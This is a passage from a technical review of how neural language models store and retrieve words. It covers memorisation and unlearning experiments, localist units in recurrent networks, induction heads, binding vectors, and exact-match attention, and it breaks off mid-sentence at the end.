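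They also used training data to identify individual weights that strongly influenced the 64 sequences. Setting about two in every 100,000 of the model's non-embedding weights to zero stopped exact recitation with only modest damage to other text. This shows that recitation can depend on very few weights. But they chose the weights for their total influence on all 64 sequences, so the result again suggests shared machinery. They found influences on memorisation throughout the model, strongest in the lower layers.

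In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for many heads that they could remove at once without making a model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They then tested how many known passages the model could still recite without those heads. The table compares the results for 32-token prompts with those from removing the same number of random heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Random heads: passages recited | Random heads: perplexity |
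|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.1 → 9.2 | 330 | 146.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.6 → 7.3 | 4,326 | 18.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 4,751 | 17.2 |

A search based on different texts selected a different set of heads, and removing those also reduced recitation, though by less. The researchers conclude that memorisation is distributed across many heads. This is plausible, but in GPT-2 XL the second search selected 558 heads for removal, so the two sets must share at least 87. A few critical heads could be among those shared heads. Removing two sets with no heads in common would be a better test.

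They also found that attention was unusually sharp on memorised text. In the intact models, heads put more than 95 percent of their attention on one token 1.4 to 1.8 times as often for memorised text as for other text, and different heads more often focused on the same token. One would expect this if a few words were strong cues. But the researchers did not report which tokens received the attention, so these might be rare words or attention sinks such as the first token. They also note that the evidence is correlational.

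Lasy and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that could account for GPT-Neo's behavior, and needed at most 5 percent of all connections. The connections that started a recitation could also keep it going, but not the reverse. The sets that stopped recitation of Wikipedia text also stopped recitation of code, emails and web pages, whereas the sets that caused recitation were more specific to one kind of text. Recitation may thus require both general machinery shared by all passages and more specific information that selects the passage. Distinctive words could contribute to that selection, but the study did not trace it to individual neurons.

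### Unlearning one prompt or the whole passage

If each passage had a single address, blocking that address should prevent any prompt from retrieving the passage. Huang and colleagues tested this by applying three unlearning methods to GPT-Neo 125M, including the method that adjusts 0.1 percent of the weights. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some started or ended at a different point in the text, and others replaced words with similar ones. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model reproduced.

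| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage, all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two methods that adjust weights, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 percent with the altered prompts. Part of the increase comes from taking the best of many attempts, and some shifted prompts included up to 20 tokens of the text the model was supposed to have forgotten. The reworded prompts included none of that text but still recovered much of it. Removing neurons, the approach that Chang and colleagues tested, resisted the altered prompts better but often made the model repeat itself.

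The 0.1 percent of weights that Stoehr and colleagues identified therefore seem to affect whether a particular prompt makes the model produce a passage more than whether the model still stores it. A developer who suppressed "dormouse" as a cue might likewise find that a prompt with other words from the scene still produces the passage.

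## Whether word-selective units hold earlier words in recurrent networks

Unlike memorised text, a word from earlier in the current input is not stored in the weights, so a unit can hold it only by staying active after the word has passed. Units in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, can do this, but MLP neurons in a transformer can't because the model computes their activations afresh for each token.

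### How a unit stays on

A recurrent network has one set of activations, called the hidden state, which it updates at every word:

$$h_t=\sigma(W x_t+U h_{t-1}+b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$. The hidden state $h_{t-1}$ is the network's only record of earlier words.

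A unit can hold a word by feeding its activation back into itself. Suppose a unit has a weight of 10 from the word "Biscuit", a weight of 10 from its own previous activation, and a constant of −5. Before the word appears, the total is about −5 and the activation is 0.01. "Biscuit" raises the total to about 5 and the activation to 0.99. At the next word, the input from "Biscuit" is gone, but the unit's previous activation keeps the total at 10 × 0.99 − 5 = 4.9, so the activation stays at 0.99. The unit stays on until some other input switches it off.

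### The superposition catastrophe

Instead of using a word-selective unit, a recurrent network can represent each word as a pattern over many units, called a distributed representation. This works for one word at a time. If the network has to hold several words in the same units, their patterns add up, and different sets of words can produce the same total. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

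| | Distributed patterns | One unit per word |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| sun | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| map | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| cat and dog together | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| sun and map together | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The hidden state shows whether the network read "cat" and "dog" or "sun" and "map" if each word has its own unit, but not if the network uses the distributed patterns. Psychologists call a unit that represents one thing by itself a localist unit. Localist units can represent fewer words, since four units can represent only four words this way, but six if each word activates a different pair.

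The superposition catastrophe concerns several items being active at once. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Word units in a network that recalls lists

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested whether a network would develop localist units if it had to hold several words at once (*Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*). Martin (2021), who tried to replicate the experiment in the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, describes it in detail. The network had 200 hidden units. It read a list of one, three, five or seven made-up three-letter words and then had to activate the output units for all of them together, regardless of order.

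The researchers scored each hidden unit's selectivity for a word as its activation for that word minus its highest activation for any other word. A unit that is fully on for one word and off for the rest scores 1. One unit scored 0.9 for "gus". The researchers counted units scoring above 0.5 as localist, including units that switched off for one word and stayed on for the others.

When the input patterns for the 30 words in the vocabulary overlapped most, networks trained on seven-word lists had localist units for an average of 21 words. Networks trained on shorter lists had fewer localist units, and those trained on single words rarely had any. We would expect this if the units develop to prevent ambiguous blends, because a single word has nothing to blend with.

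A vocabulary of 300 words is too large for 200 units to have one word each. With this vocabulary, the researchers found no word units, but they found many units that responded to every word containing a certain letter. Networks trained on single words had none of these letter units, those trained on three-word lists had about six, and those trained on lists of five or seven words had about 28. The letter units didn't solve the problem completely, since the networks recalled only about 20 percent of the seven-word lists correctly.

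### Letter units and new words

The same researchers then asked which kind of representation lets a network recall words it has never seen (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*). They again used 200 hidden units, but now the network had to spell out the words one by one in the right order. Ten beginnings, ten vowels and ten endings gave 1,000 possible words. They trained networks on 30 or 300 of these, one at a time or in lists of up to nine, and tested them on the rest.

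| Training | Recall of new words | Letter units above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, 30 in vocabulary | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, 300 in vocabulary | 100% | 0 |
| Lists, 30 in vocabulary | almost none | 0 |
| Lists, 300 in vocabulary | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The networks trained on lists learned their own vocabularies about equally well, getting around half of six-word lists right. A network trained on the same 30 words one at a time could recall most new words, so the small vocabulary alone can't explain the failure on new words. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on lists of those words resolved ambiguous blends by selecting the most likely familiar words, which left it unable to produce new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fitted each blend for this to work, and the network developed letter units instead, which can represent new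 words because new words contain the same letters.

The last two rows also show that a recurrent network can hold lists of familiar words without any localist units. The network in the 2014 experiment did develop them with 30 words, but it had a different task and, in the condition with the most localist units, inputs that were more similar to each other.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that a hard task or long training alone produces selective units. They trained networks with fewer and fewer hidden units on single words. The smallest, with ten, needed 10 million training trials, and still no unit scored above 0.5. When they repeated the whole set of simulations five times, only the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary developed letter units, about 12 each on average.

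Letter units can't be the whole solution, however. If a network has read "ban" and "cop", the units for all six letters are on, but the same units would be on for "bap" and "con", "bon" and "cap", or "bop" and "can". For six words with no letters in common, there are 518,400 ways to combine the letters. Martin takes an older example of the catastrophe from Rosenblatt, in which one unit represents a triangle, one a square, one the top of the picture and one the bottom. If all four are on, either shape could be at the top, even though every unit is perfectly selective. Since the network often recalled lists of new words in order, it must also have represented which letters belonged together. It could have done this with other hidden units or with differences in how strongly the letter units were active.

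### Removing single units

Bowers and colleagues tested the network with letter units, which had 200 units in total, by removing each unit with a selectivity above 0.1, one at a time. After each removal, they tested the network on all 1,000 words singly. Of the units they removed, 29 switched on for a letter. Removing one of these 29 made the network fail on an average of 25 percent of the words containing that letter, and on almost no others.

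But removing the more selective units did less damage. Removing the 14 units that scored 0.5 or more caused failures on 16 percent of the relevant words on average, compared with 33 percent for the 15 less selective units. For the five units that scored 0.8 or more, the average was 3 percent. The clearest example is the letter "i", which had two units. Removing the one that scored 0.99 had no effect, while removing the one that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing "i".

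Some of the selective units had duplicates, which may have protected the network when one was removed, but four of the eight units whose removal had no effect were the only ones for their letter. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the network probably also had a distributed code for letters such as "x". They point out that a theory of localist units does not require every unit to be indispensable, since a brain would need spare copies.

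Another four units each switched off for one letter and stayed on for the others. Removing one that switched off for "o" made the network fail on every word without an "o". Most of the network's vocabulary depended on this unit, but that doesn't mean the unit stored all those words.

### Detecting a word and holding it

In both experiments, the researchers recorded the hidden units while presenting each word on its own. The recordings therefore show that a unit responds to "gus", but not that it stays active while the network reads the next six words. The removal experiment does not show that the unit holds the word either. The unit was missing both when the network read the word and when it recalled it, so a failure could mean that the network never registered the letter.

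Martin recorded units at every position in the list, in new networks trained on the 2014 task. In one set of networks trained on seven-word lists, with a lower threshold of 0.1, about 39 units were selective for the first word, and about 13 of these were selective for the same word in every position. But the scores depended on which word the network was reading at the time, so if a unit held "gus" and stayed on during the following words, this would count as a response to the wrong word. A perfect holding unit would therefore appear selective only in the first position. Martin's result shows that some units detect a word wherever it occurs and that most change their response with position, but it doesn't show whether any unit holds a word.

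To test this directly, a researcher could give the network many lists that start with "gus" and many that start with other words, then check whether the unit's activation several words later still differs between the two kinds. The researcher could then switch the unit off after the network has read "gus". If the network lost "gus" but kept the rest of the list, the unit would have been holding it.

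Martin also failed to reproduce the main finding of 2014. No trained network had a unit that scored above 0.5, and longer lists didn't lead to more selective units. With 30 words, networks trained on single words had 39 units above 0.1, the same number as those trained on seven-word lists. A unit can also look selective for a word before any training. Untrained networks with the same kind of random starting weights had about as many units above 0.1, including one that scored 0.498 for a word.

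This doesn't refute the original result, because the networks failed to train with the original settings and Martin had to change several. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 21 word units above 0.5 in one network, and an even less likely one for the letter units in the 300-word networks. Each letter occurs in 30 of the 300 words, and Martin estimates a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>41</sup> that a random unit would separate those 30 from the rest. More likely, localist units are one of several solutions, and which one a network learns depends on details of its training.

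A unit can also be selective without being connected with memory. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks to sort single patterns into ten categories, a task that required no memory between inputs. Their standard networks still had about 18 selective units on average, though at a selectivity threshold of only 0.05. Randomly disabling 90 percent of the hidden units during training raised the average to 74, perhaps because duplicate units protect against such losses. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) found localist units when a network learned to assign many photographs of faces to the same output, but none when it learned random patterns.

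### Units that keep information for a long time

Later recurrent language models mostly used LSTM units (short for long short-term memory), which control how much of their content they keep. Each unit has a stored value

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content and the input gate $i_t$ determines how much of it to add. The forget gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value survives. If $f$ stays at 0.9, an input's contribution falls to 35 percent after 10 steps and 12 percent after 20. At 0.99, 37 percent remains after 100 steps. One can summarise this as a timescale,

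$$\tau=-\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

which is the number of steps until 37 percent is left. It is about 9.5 for $f=0.9$ and 99.5 for $f=0.99$.

This calculation covers only what a unit keeps by itself. In practice, the gates change at every step, and other units can pass information back to it. A more direct measure is to run the network on two texts that are identical except for one early word, and count the steps after that word until the unit's activations match again.

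Neither measure shows what information the unit keeps. Replacing "boy" with "boys" might change a unit's activation for ten words because the unit tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. In that case, replacing "boy" with "girl" would not change the activation. To show that the unit holds "boy", a researcher would have to replace the word with many others, including other singular nouns, and find a lasting difference each time.

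The known long-lasting units seem to hold this more general kind of information. According to Martin's review, Karpathy and colleagues found LSTM units that stay active inside quotation marks, parentheses or the "if" statements of computer code. The network could keep track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although its training passed error signals back over only 100 characters. The "if" unit comes closest to holding a specific word, since it becomes active at the word "if". But the unit tracks whether the statement is still open, and it would lose this information when the statement ends, even if the word mattered later.

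Lakretz and colleagues studied sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the girl", in which the network has to remember that the subject is plural after reading "car". Martin reports that they found one unit for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Removing these units impaired the network's grammar when another noun came between subject and verb, but not in short sentences like "The boys greet the girl". This is better evidence that units hold information than the recall experiments provide, because the damage appeared only when the network had to keep the information across other words. But the units held the subject's number, which "boys" shares with every other plural noun.

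Even a unit that controls the output may not be the only place where a network keeps the information. In an LSTM trained on product reviews, Radford and colleagues found a unit that predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. Setting the unit high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews, so it passed an injection test. But Donnelly and Roegiest later found that removing it reduced accuracy only slightly. When they removed 4,000 of the 4,096 units, starting with the most informative, the remaining 96 still predicted sentiment about as well as the original unit had alone.

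None of the LSTM units in Martin's review holds a specific word from earlier in the text. Martin also trained LSTMs on the 2014 recall task, which requires holding specific words. The networks recalled 98 percent of seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary, and no unit scored above 0.1 for any word. The score could have missed units that hold words at later positions, but it should have detected them at the first. These networks apparently held seven words at once using distributed patterns, which shows that the superposition catastrophe doesn't force a network to use word units.

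### Why the results do not carry over to transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that passes from one token to the next within a layer. If an "Ireland" neuron is active ten tokens after "Ireland", attention must have brought information about the word to the later token, and the neuron responded to it there rather than staying active throughout. The neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the previous token presumably work this way. So activity that would suggest storage in a recurrent network more likely indicates retrieval in a transformer.

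Blending is also less of a problem in a transformer, because it caches separate keys and values for each token, so "cat" and "dog" don't have to share one set of units. Garagnani (2024) argues in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* that standard feed-forward networks, which have no such cache, can't keep several concepts active together. Blending can still occur in a transformer when a head attends to both words, because it adds their value vectors together, but the separate entries remain available to other heads and later tokens.

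The recall experiments also used artificial words with no meaning or grammar, and every word was equally likely in any position. Martin suggests that dedicating a unit to one word may have had little downside for these networks, because there were no relationships between words to represent. A language model has to represent many such relationships. This could make dedicated units a greater disadvantage or, as Martin also notes, it could make blends more likely and selective units more useful.

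## How transformers retrieve earlier words from the context

A transformer's cache keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token in every attention head. Llama 2 7B stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token, each with 128 numbers. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) describes attention as a smooth form of dictionary lookup.

The design of attention therefore makes the cache a memory addressed by content. Experiments are needed to determine which part of a key serves as the address. It could be a single coordinate that responds to a particular word or a pattern spread over many coordinates.

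### Completing a repeated name

Suppose the input is "Clara Voss opened the door. Nobody answered, so Clara". The model is likely to continue with "Voss", even if it has never seen the name before. It can do this with two attention heads in different layers. If each name is one token, they work as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from "Voss" to "Clara" and adds information about "Clara" to the residual stream at "Voss".
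2. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, forms a query at the second "Clara" that matches any token preceded by "Clara". The key at "Voss" now carries this information, so it matches.
3. The induction head copies the value at "Voss", which represents the word itself, to the second "Clara". This raises the score of "Voss" as the next token.

"Clara" is the address here and "Voss" is the content, and both are available at the same token. If the match score is 5 at "Voss" and 0 at the other ten tokens, "Voss" receives

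$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+10}\approx 94\%$$

of the attention.

Brösamle found this circuit in tiny two-layer models with one head per layer. The models were given pairs of arbitrary tokens, then the first token of each pair again in random order, and had to predict its partner. In an ordinary softmax model, the heads also put some attention on other tokens. When the same first token had appeared with several partners, this model spread its predictions over them. Ordinary attention can therefore return a blend of several items for one address.

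In the book experiments, an induction head can supply "Rabbit" after "White" by copying it from an earlier mention in the prompt, without any memorised text. Dinh and colleagues left "the first attention head" out of their suppression experiment because they considered it an induction head and not specific to memory. If they mean the first head in the bottom layer, it can't be an induction head in the sense above, because no earlier layer has passed information about "Clara" to the position of "Voss". It would also be odd to exclude an induction head from a study of attention as memory, since induction heads are one of the clearest cases of retrieval by content.

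### Swapping queries, keys and values

Dinh and colleagues swapped attention values between pairs of prompts, such as one about the capital of Ireland and one about the capital of Norway. Models then gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90 percent of cases. Swapping both keys and values always produced the other prompt's answer. When the researchers swapped only the keys, models still answered the original question correctly 30 to 40 percent of the time. The swap applied only while the model read the prompt, and after the first generated token the model went back to using its own queries, keys and values.

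When keys and values are swapped together, the design almost guarantees the result. Suppose both prompts end in "is" and the swap covers every layer. The residual stream at "is" starts with the same embedding in both prompts, so the first layer computes the same query. It compares this query with the keys from the Norway prompt and reads that prompt's values, so it produces the same output as in the Norway prompt. The second layer then receives the same stream as in the Norway prompt, and so on up to the last layer. The model therefore has to answer "Oslo" if it has learned the capital of Norway. If the prompts end in different tokens, the match isn't exact, but everything the last token reads from the rest of the text still comes from the Norway prompt.

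Dinh and colleagues considered swapping queries equivalent to swapping keys and values together, so they did not test it separately. The two swaps are equivalent in the attention formula for one layer, but not in a whole model. In the later layers, queries taken from the Norway prompt already carry information about Norway. When the keys and values are swapped instead, the model recomputes its queries from what it has just read. Swapping the queries would test whether a query formed in one prompt can find the right item in another. Studies of binding have since done something similar.

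The other two results depend on whether the country names are in the same position in both prompts. If "Ireland" and "Norway" are both the fourth token, the keys from the Norway prompt will probably still direct attention to the fourth token, where the value for "Ireland" remains, so swapping the keys should lower accuracy only slightly. If the names are in different positions, attention goes to the wrong word. The fall in accuracy to 30 to 40 percent may therefore partly reflect how many pairs had different layouts. Swapping the values should likewise work best when the model attends to the same positions in both prompts. Reporting the results separately for pairs with the country in the same position and in different positions would show how much this matters.

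The swaps test queries, keys and values as a whole, not individual neurons. In Llama 2 7B, swapping all the keys changes 131,072 key coordinates at each token of the prompt. The results would be the same whether one coordinate or all of them carried the address.

### Binding vectors

Retrieval is harder when the context contains several similar items. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for Bob's city. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, a problem that psychologists call binding.

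Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model attaches the same abstract label to "Alice" and "France", and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand". To identify Bob's country, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's. They call these labels binding IDs and suggest that each is a vector added to the word's representation.

They first checked that the label isn't just the token's position. They changed the rotary position encoding to reverse the order of the two names for attention, leaving the rest of their activations unchanged. This hardly affected the answers. They then estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 examples, which cancelled out the differences between individual names and countries. Adding this difference to one item and subtracting it from the other should swap their labels. The table shows accuracy in LLaMA 30B, measured against the original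 text.

| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, in all three versions | 97 to 98% | 100% |

Accuracy was near zero because the model consistently gave the other person's city, whereas accuracy near 50 percent would have suggested that it was guessing. Swapping both sets of labels restored the right answers, as expected if the model compares labels and doesn't depend on any particular one. The results with random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

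The labels also form a continuous space. Combinations of two label differences often worked as new labels, but accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the labels of the two pairs were too close together. Labels estimated from one task can work in another. In a version of the capitals task with three people, labels from a task about fruit gave 80 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the task's own labels and 31 percent for random vectors. Labels from a task based on short biographies reached only 47 percent. The researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

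In this scheme, the model uses "Bob" to find a label and the label to find "Thailand", so the name isn't the country's direct address. A unit selective for "Bob" could help with the first step, but it couldn't be the label, because the model uses the same label for whoever comes second. The experiments changed whole residual-stream vectors, so they don't show whether the labels are concentrated in a few coordinates.

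### Pointers and addresses in stories

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces retrieval through the layers of Llama 3 70B. In one story given to the model, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds.

Researchers found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model has to answer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the information forward. An induction head is simpler because the previous-token head copies a word's identity only to the next token.

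The model answers the question using two lookbacks in sequence. The references are ordering IDs, which mark whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. The token "coffee" holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model matches these IDs and finds that the answer is the second drink. It then uses "second drink" as a new pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

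In the most convincing test, the model gives an answer that is correct for neither of the two stories used. In the original story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The alternate story has the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the alternate story into the original. If the stream held the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story.

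Copying the stream between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", while copying it after layer 56 made it answer "tea". The model apparently holds a pointer for about 18 layers, then replaces it with the word within the next few. The results were consistent across 80 story pairs, but the researchers used only stories with two characters, and only those the model answered correctly.

In the same tests, Prakash and colleagues could also redirect retrieval by changing only a small set of directions in the stream. They chose these directions from combinations of coordinates because they consider individual coordinates a poor unit of analysis. They didn't test whether changing a few coordinates would work as well.

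*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes identifying who or what the answer is from reproducing the exact name as it appears in the prompt. It reports that late attention layers can copy a name by themselves, but only if they can attend to the name's context.

### Retrieval by position and by word

Two people or two drinks are easy to tell apart by their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked what happens with 20 groups of items, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer. A short version of their test shows how they separated them:

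| | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the altered input into the original, just before the layer where retrieval starts. If the copied stream points to a position, it points to the second pair, and the model should answer "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it points directly to "pie", the model should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

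In Gemma 2 2B, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups in the list, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were items from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and partly compensated for this. The researchers found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

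The lexical mechanism comes closest to using a word as an address, but it is limited because a transformer can attend only to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can add information about "Tim" to the residual stream at "tea", so it can find "tea" directly when a later question is about Tim. It can't add "tea" to the stream at "Tim" because "tea" comes later in the sentence. The reflexive mechanism matters most for questions like "Who loves tea?", where the model needs an extra step that produces a pointer to "Tim".

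To confirm that this pointer isn't simply the answer, the researchers changed the altered input so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. Copying the stream before retrieval no longer produced the altered input's answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state thus seems to contain a pointer that works only if its target is in the context.

They also described the mixture with a formula. The score of group $i$ is

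$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_L\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_R\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, word and direct pointer select. The two indicator terms add weight to exactly one group, while the bell curve $\mathcal N$ spreads the positional signal over neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and the weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ depend on the groups selected. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The formula's score is for predictions averaged over 150 tests of each combination, so it would probably predict single answers less well.

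Leaving out the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the last item in each group was the answer, but hardly changed it when the first item was. The lexical mechanism also weakened when the researchers put thousands of tokens of filler between the groups. How well a word works as an address therefore depends on where the answer is and how long the text is.

### Comparing queries and keys

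The experiments on stories and lists changed the residual stream, from which attention computes its queries and keys. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, intervened on the queries and keys directly. They told the model that a rabbit was in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then that the contents of R and S had been swapped, and asked what was in Box R.

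A transformer can't change the keys and values of earlier tokens when it reads about an exchange, so it has to record the change at a later token or work out the consequences when it answers. Oh and Demberg found that it mainly works them out when it answers. Copying activations from the end of the exchange sentence had only a limited effect, while copying them from the last token before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about all three boxes. The model seems to keep the original pairs and redirect its pointer from R's label to S's when the question comes.

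In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 percent of the questions, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size. Within this circuit, one group of heads appeared to follow the pointer. For each of these heads, the researchers averaged the queries and keys for each binding label and used the differences to change one label into another. If a head compares labels, changing only the query or only the keys should redirect its attention, but changing both in the same way should not. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the new target versus the old one.

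| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B fits the prediction well. Changing the query increased the preference for the new target over the old one by a factor of about 14 ($e^{2.66}\approx 14$), and changing the keys as well cancelled this effect. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller. In the two Llama models, changing the query did little, and changing both left most of the shift in place or increased it. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. They also raise the possibility that adding an average difference is too simple a way to change the labels.

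Redirecting attention doesn't always change the model's answer. In Gemma 2 9B, changing only the keys at the box names moved attention by 1.92 but hardly affected the answers' scores. Changing the keys at the objects moved attention by 2.25 and strongly raised the new answer's score. A key coordinate could similarly affect attention without influencing what the model retrieves.

### When a network learns abstract addresses

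Models don't always use labels that are independent of the words. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on sequences of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeated either the first or the second. After one example, a network had to apply the same pattern to different tokens. To test for an abstract rule, they replaced the average vector for "repeat the first" with the one for "repeat the second" and counted how often the answer changed to match.

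With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, this worked in 5 percent of cases, although the network had learned the task. With 500 or more tokens, it worked nearly every time. It also worked 98 percent of the time when any token could fill either role, but almost never when each token always had the same role in training, which let the network rely on associations with particular tokens. With a small vocabulary, the network failed once the researchers reversed the roles.

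The networks trained on small vocabularies eventually developed the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they had learned the task. The researchers observed consistent patterns in a task that required binding. Even networks without attention showed similar signs of abstract rules. The researchers conclude that varied data matter more than architecture.

These tasks are small and artificial, but they suggest why a model trained on varied text would use abstract labels to distinguish earlier words. They are weaker evidence about memorised text. A character in a novel that appears many times in the training data keeps the same companions and events, which is closer to the case where each token has a fixed role. A model could therefore use abstract labels for names in the current input and still respond to particular words when it recites a book.

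### Exact matches and random-access machines

Brösamle studied a form of attention that works much more like an ordinary computer's memory. It reduces every number in a query or key to its sign, +1 or −1. Each query then retrieves the value of the latest earlier token whose key is exactly the same:

$$o_i=\begin{cases}v_\ell, & \ell=\max\{j<i : k_j=q_i\}\ \text{if such a } j \text{ exists}\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

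The cache becomes a dictionary in the programming sense. A new entry replaces any old entry with the same key, and lookup time doesn't depend on the length of the text. With 64 coordinates per key, a head has $2^{64}$ possible addresses.

The paper relates this to a word-RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory cell directly by its address. For every word-RAM program, there is a transformer with exact-match attention that produces the same output, provided it can write out its intermediate steps as text. When the program stores a number at address 4,217, the transformer writes the address and the number as tokens. To read that address later, it forms a query for 4,217 and finds the latest match, so it retrieves the most recently stored number. The number of tokens per program step grows in proportion to the number of bits in each memory cell.

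Conversely, a word-RAM with large enough memory cells can run any such transformer, and the time per token depends on the transformer's size but not on the length of the text. Ordinary attention takes longer per token as the text grows because it compares each query with all earlier keys.

These theorems show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but they don't show that training produces such weights. Brösamle constructs the weights for the proof, and the construction uses no position encodings or normalisation. The theorems also don't apply directly to softmax attention, where a near match still gets weight. For example, if a query and key each consist of 64 values of +1 or −1 and match completely, their score is 64, or 8 after the usual division by $\sqrt{64}$. Flipping one sign in the key lowers the score to 7.75 and reduces the key's weight relative to any other key by about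 22 percent. With exact matching, the same change would prevent the query from finding the entry.

Brösamle also trained language models of up to 834 million parameters with exact-match attention. Those with at least 77 million parameters predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers with 55 to 57 percent as many parameters, and they were worse at finding a number hidden in a long text. In the largest model, about 10 percent of the heads never found a match. Its dictionaries held an average of 1,700 entries per head after 16,000 tokens, so more than nine tokens shared each address on average, and only the latest remained available.

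### Single coordinates or directions

The models that learned pairs of tokens show why one coordinate can't be a word's whole address. A model with exact-match attention handled 4,096 pairs almost perfectly, although its keys had only 64 coordinates, too few to give each cue its own. A coordinate's sign can only divide the cues into two groups, so each coordinate supplied at most one bit of the address, and the model needed at least 12 signs to tell 4,096 cues apart ($2^{12}=4{,}096$). In ordinary attention, even that bit has no fixed coordinate, because rotating a pair of query and key coordinates together doesn't change the head's behavior.

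The most direct evidence from trained language models comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collected queries and keys from prompts that placed nine objects in nine boxes, using heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attended to the right box at least 30 percent of the time. For each kind of information, they compared keys that matched the query with keys that did not:

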